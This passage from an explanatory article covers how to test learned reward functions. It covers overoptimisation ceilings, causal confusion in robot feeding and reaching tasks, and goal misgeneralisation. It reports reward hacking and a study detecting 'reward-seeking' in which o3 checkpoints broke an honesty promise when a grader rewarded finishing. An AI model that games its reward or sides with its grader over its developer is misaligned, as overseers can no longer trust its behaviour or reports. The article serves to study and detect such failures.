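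How far one can safely go depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the task as picking from responses whose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, of which a share $p$ suits any one prompt. With a divergence of at most $K$, the gain is at most

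$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling. More data raises it only slowly, by about 38% when going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a million. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

A reward model's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well it works in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used the judges' choices to train other models to write stories. Some judges reasoned before each verdict, and others gave only the verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on held-out stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the reference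 judge gave higher ratings to the writers trained with verdict-only judges.

With 4-billion-parameter judges and writers, the writer trained by a verdict-only judge peaked at a rating of 961. The writer trained by a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a writer trained by a reasoning judge without special training. The reference judge also gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share blind spots with the verdict-only judges. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that had already found accuracy to be a poor predictor of the trained policy's quality.

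Sometimes the exploited mistake is easy to see. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. Reading a few high-scoring responses would reveal such a fault, and would also have revealed the distilled Qwen3 student's endless repetition. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in quality across training methods and model sizes. Scale reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward and clean data still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

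Because of short-horizon bias, learned losses and update rules need longer runs too.

### Changing the environment or the student

If the right and wrong features always occur together in an environment, more training there cannot reveal that a learned reward tracks the wrong one. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The student goes to A and appears to have the right goal. If A later becomes unreachable, the student goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome. A tester can find this error by blocking the outcome the learned reward ranks highest and seeing what the student does next.

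Causal confusion means relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right one. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, most example trajectories brought the spoon to the patient's mouth from the front. The reward network learned to favour a lower signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance. In front of the face, lowering the difference also shortens the distance, but the trained robot went on to move the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the network gave a slight bonus for speed because fast movement accompanied success in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

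Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot's performance, but it did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was one the task needed. Missing inputs did more damage. When the feeding reward's inputs left out the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than the policy's limited view. It is therefore worth listing what the goal depends on before any training and checking that the reward's inputs include it.

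Tien and colleagues also found that EPIC distance could be misleading here. Rewards learned from error-prone comparisons were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect comparisons when measured on the reward's training data, but further from it on the states that new policies visited. Adding a penalty for leaving the training data made performance worse, because the policy exploited the penalty as well.

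One can also look inside the network to see whether it relies on the wrong feature. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, to guess what a grid-world reward had learned, and then tested the guess in an altered grid. The reward gave roughly zero for reaching the goal and would have drawn an agent to an object that destroyed it.

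A student can pursue the wrong feature even when its reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) distinguishes this problem, called goal misgeneralisation, from confusion in the reward itself. Its example is the game CoinRun, where agents rewarded for collecting a coin that is always on the right may learn to run right instead. The two problems can be told apart by scoring the failed behaviour and the intended behaviour with the frozen reward. If the failed behaviour scores higher, the fault is in the reward. Otherwise, it is in the student.

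Testing an objective on students with a different algorithm, network or body shows whether it depends on the students it was learned with. A general update rule should also be tested on different tasks, since the released DiscoRL rule did worse on small tasks than its benchmark results suggested it would.

### Whether the student has learned to please its grader

A language model may learn to work out what its grader rewards and then do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Such a model can pass every test above, because graders usually reward the behaviour their designers intended. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking in that the model may behave perfectly while the grader is right. It becomes dangerous when the grader is wrong or absent.

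To detect it, they change what the model believes about its grader.

1. Write thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, about a world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as users or the developer, prefers the opposite.
2. Write a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behaviour.

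Let $p_1$ be how often the behaviour appears in the copy that learned that the grader prefers it, and $p_2$ how often it appears in the copy that learned that the grader prefers the opposite. The measure is the difference in log-odds,

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2},$$

which is positive if the model sides with the grader. A prompt that stated the preferences would be simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents have to set two authorities against each other because, in early trials, models took one authority's preference as evidence of what the others wanted.

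Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model could finish one of the tasks only by breaking a promise to be honest.

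| o3 checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The model's tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run, on average, across 14 coding evaluations. These used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The model's behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it had not simply become more responsive to the documents. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

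These results come from coding tasks, and the o3 checkpoints are not the released model. A small gap is weaker evidence than a large one because, on some tasks, the fine-tuned models rarely recalled the new belief, so their behaviour might not have changed even if they were reward-seekers. The method also only works on a student that can hold beliefs about a grader, so it can't be used on the small robot and grid-world agents in most of the other tests.

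### Matching the tests to the use

Since few projects can afford every test, the intended use should decide where most of the effort goes.

| Use | Tests that matter most | Faults they catch |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training | New students on the frozen objective, trained for longer than the students used to learn it | Objectives that suit one student or only the start of training |
| Teaching a student | Harder optimisation with the designer's score plotted throughout; for language models, changed beliefs about the grader | Mistakes the student exploits, and students that follow the grader over the developer |
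| Transfer to new dynamics | Changed environments; where the true reward is available, EPIC, or STARC with the new dynamics | Rewards for accompanying features or for actions that no longer work |
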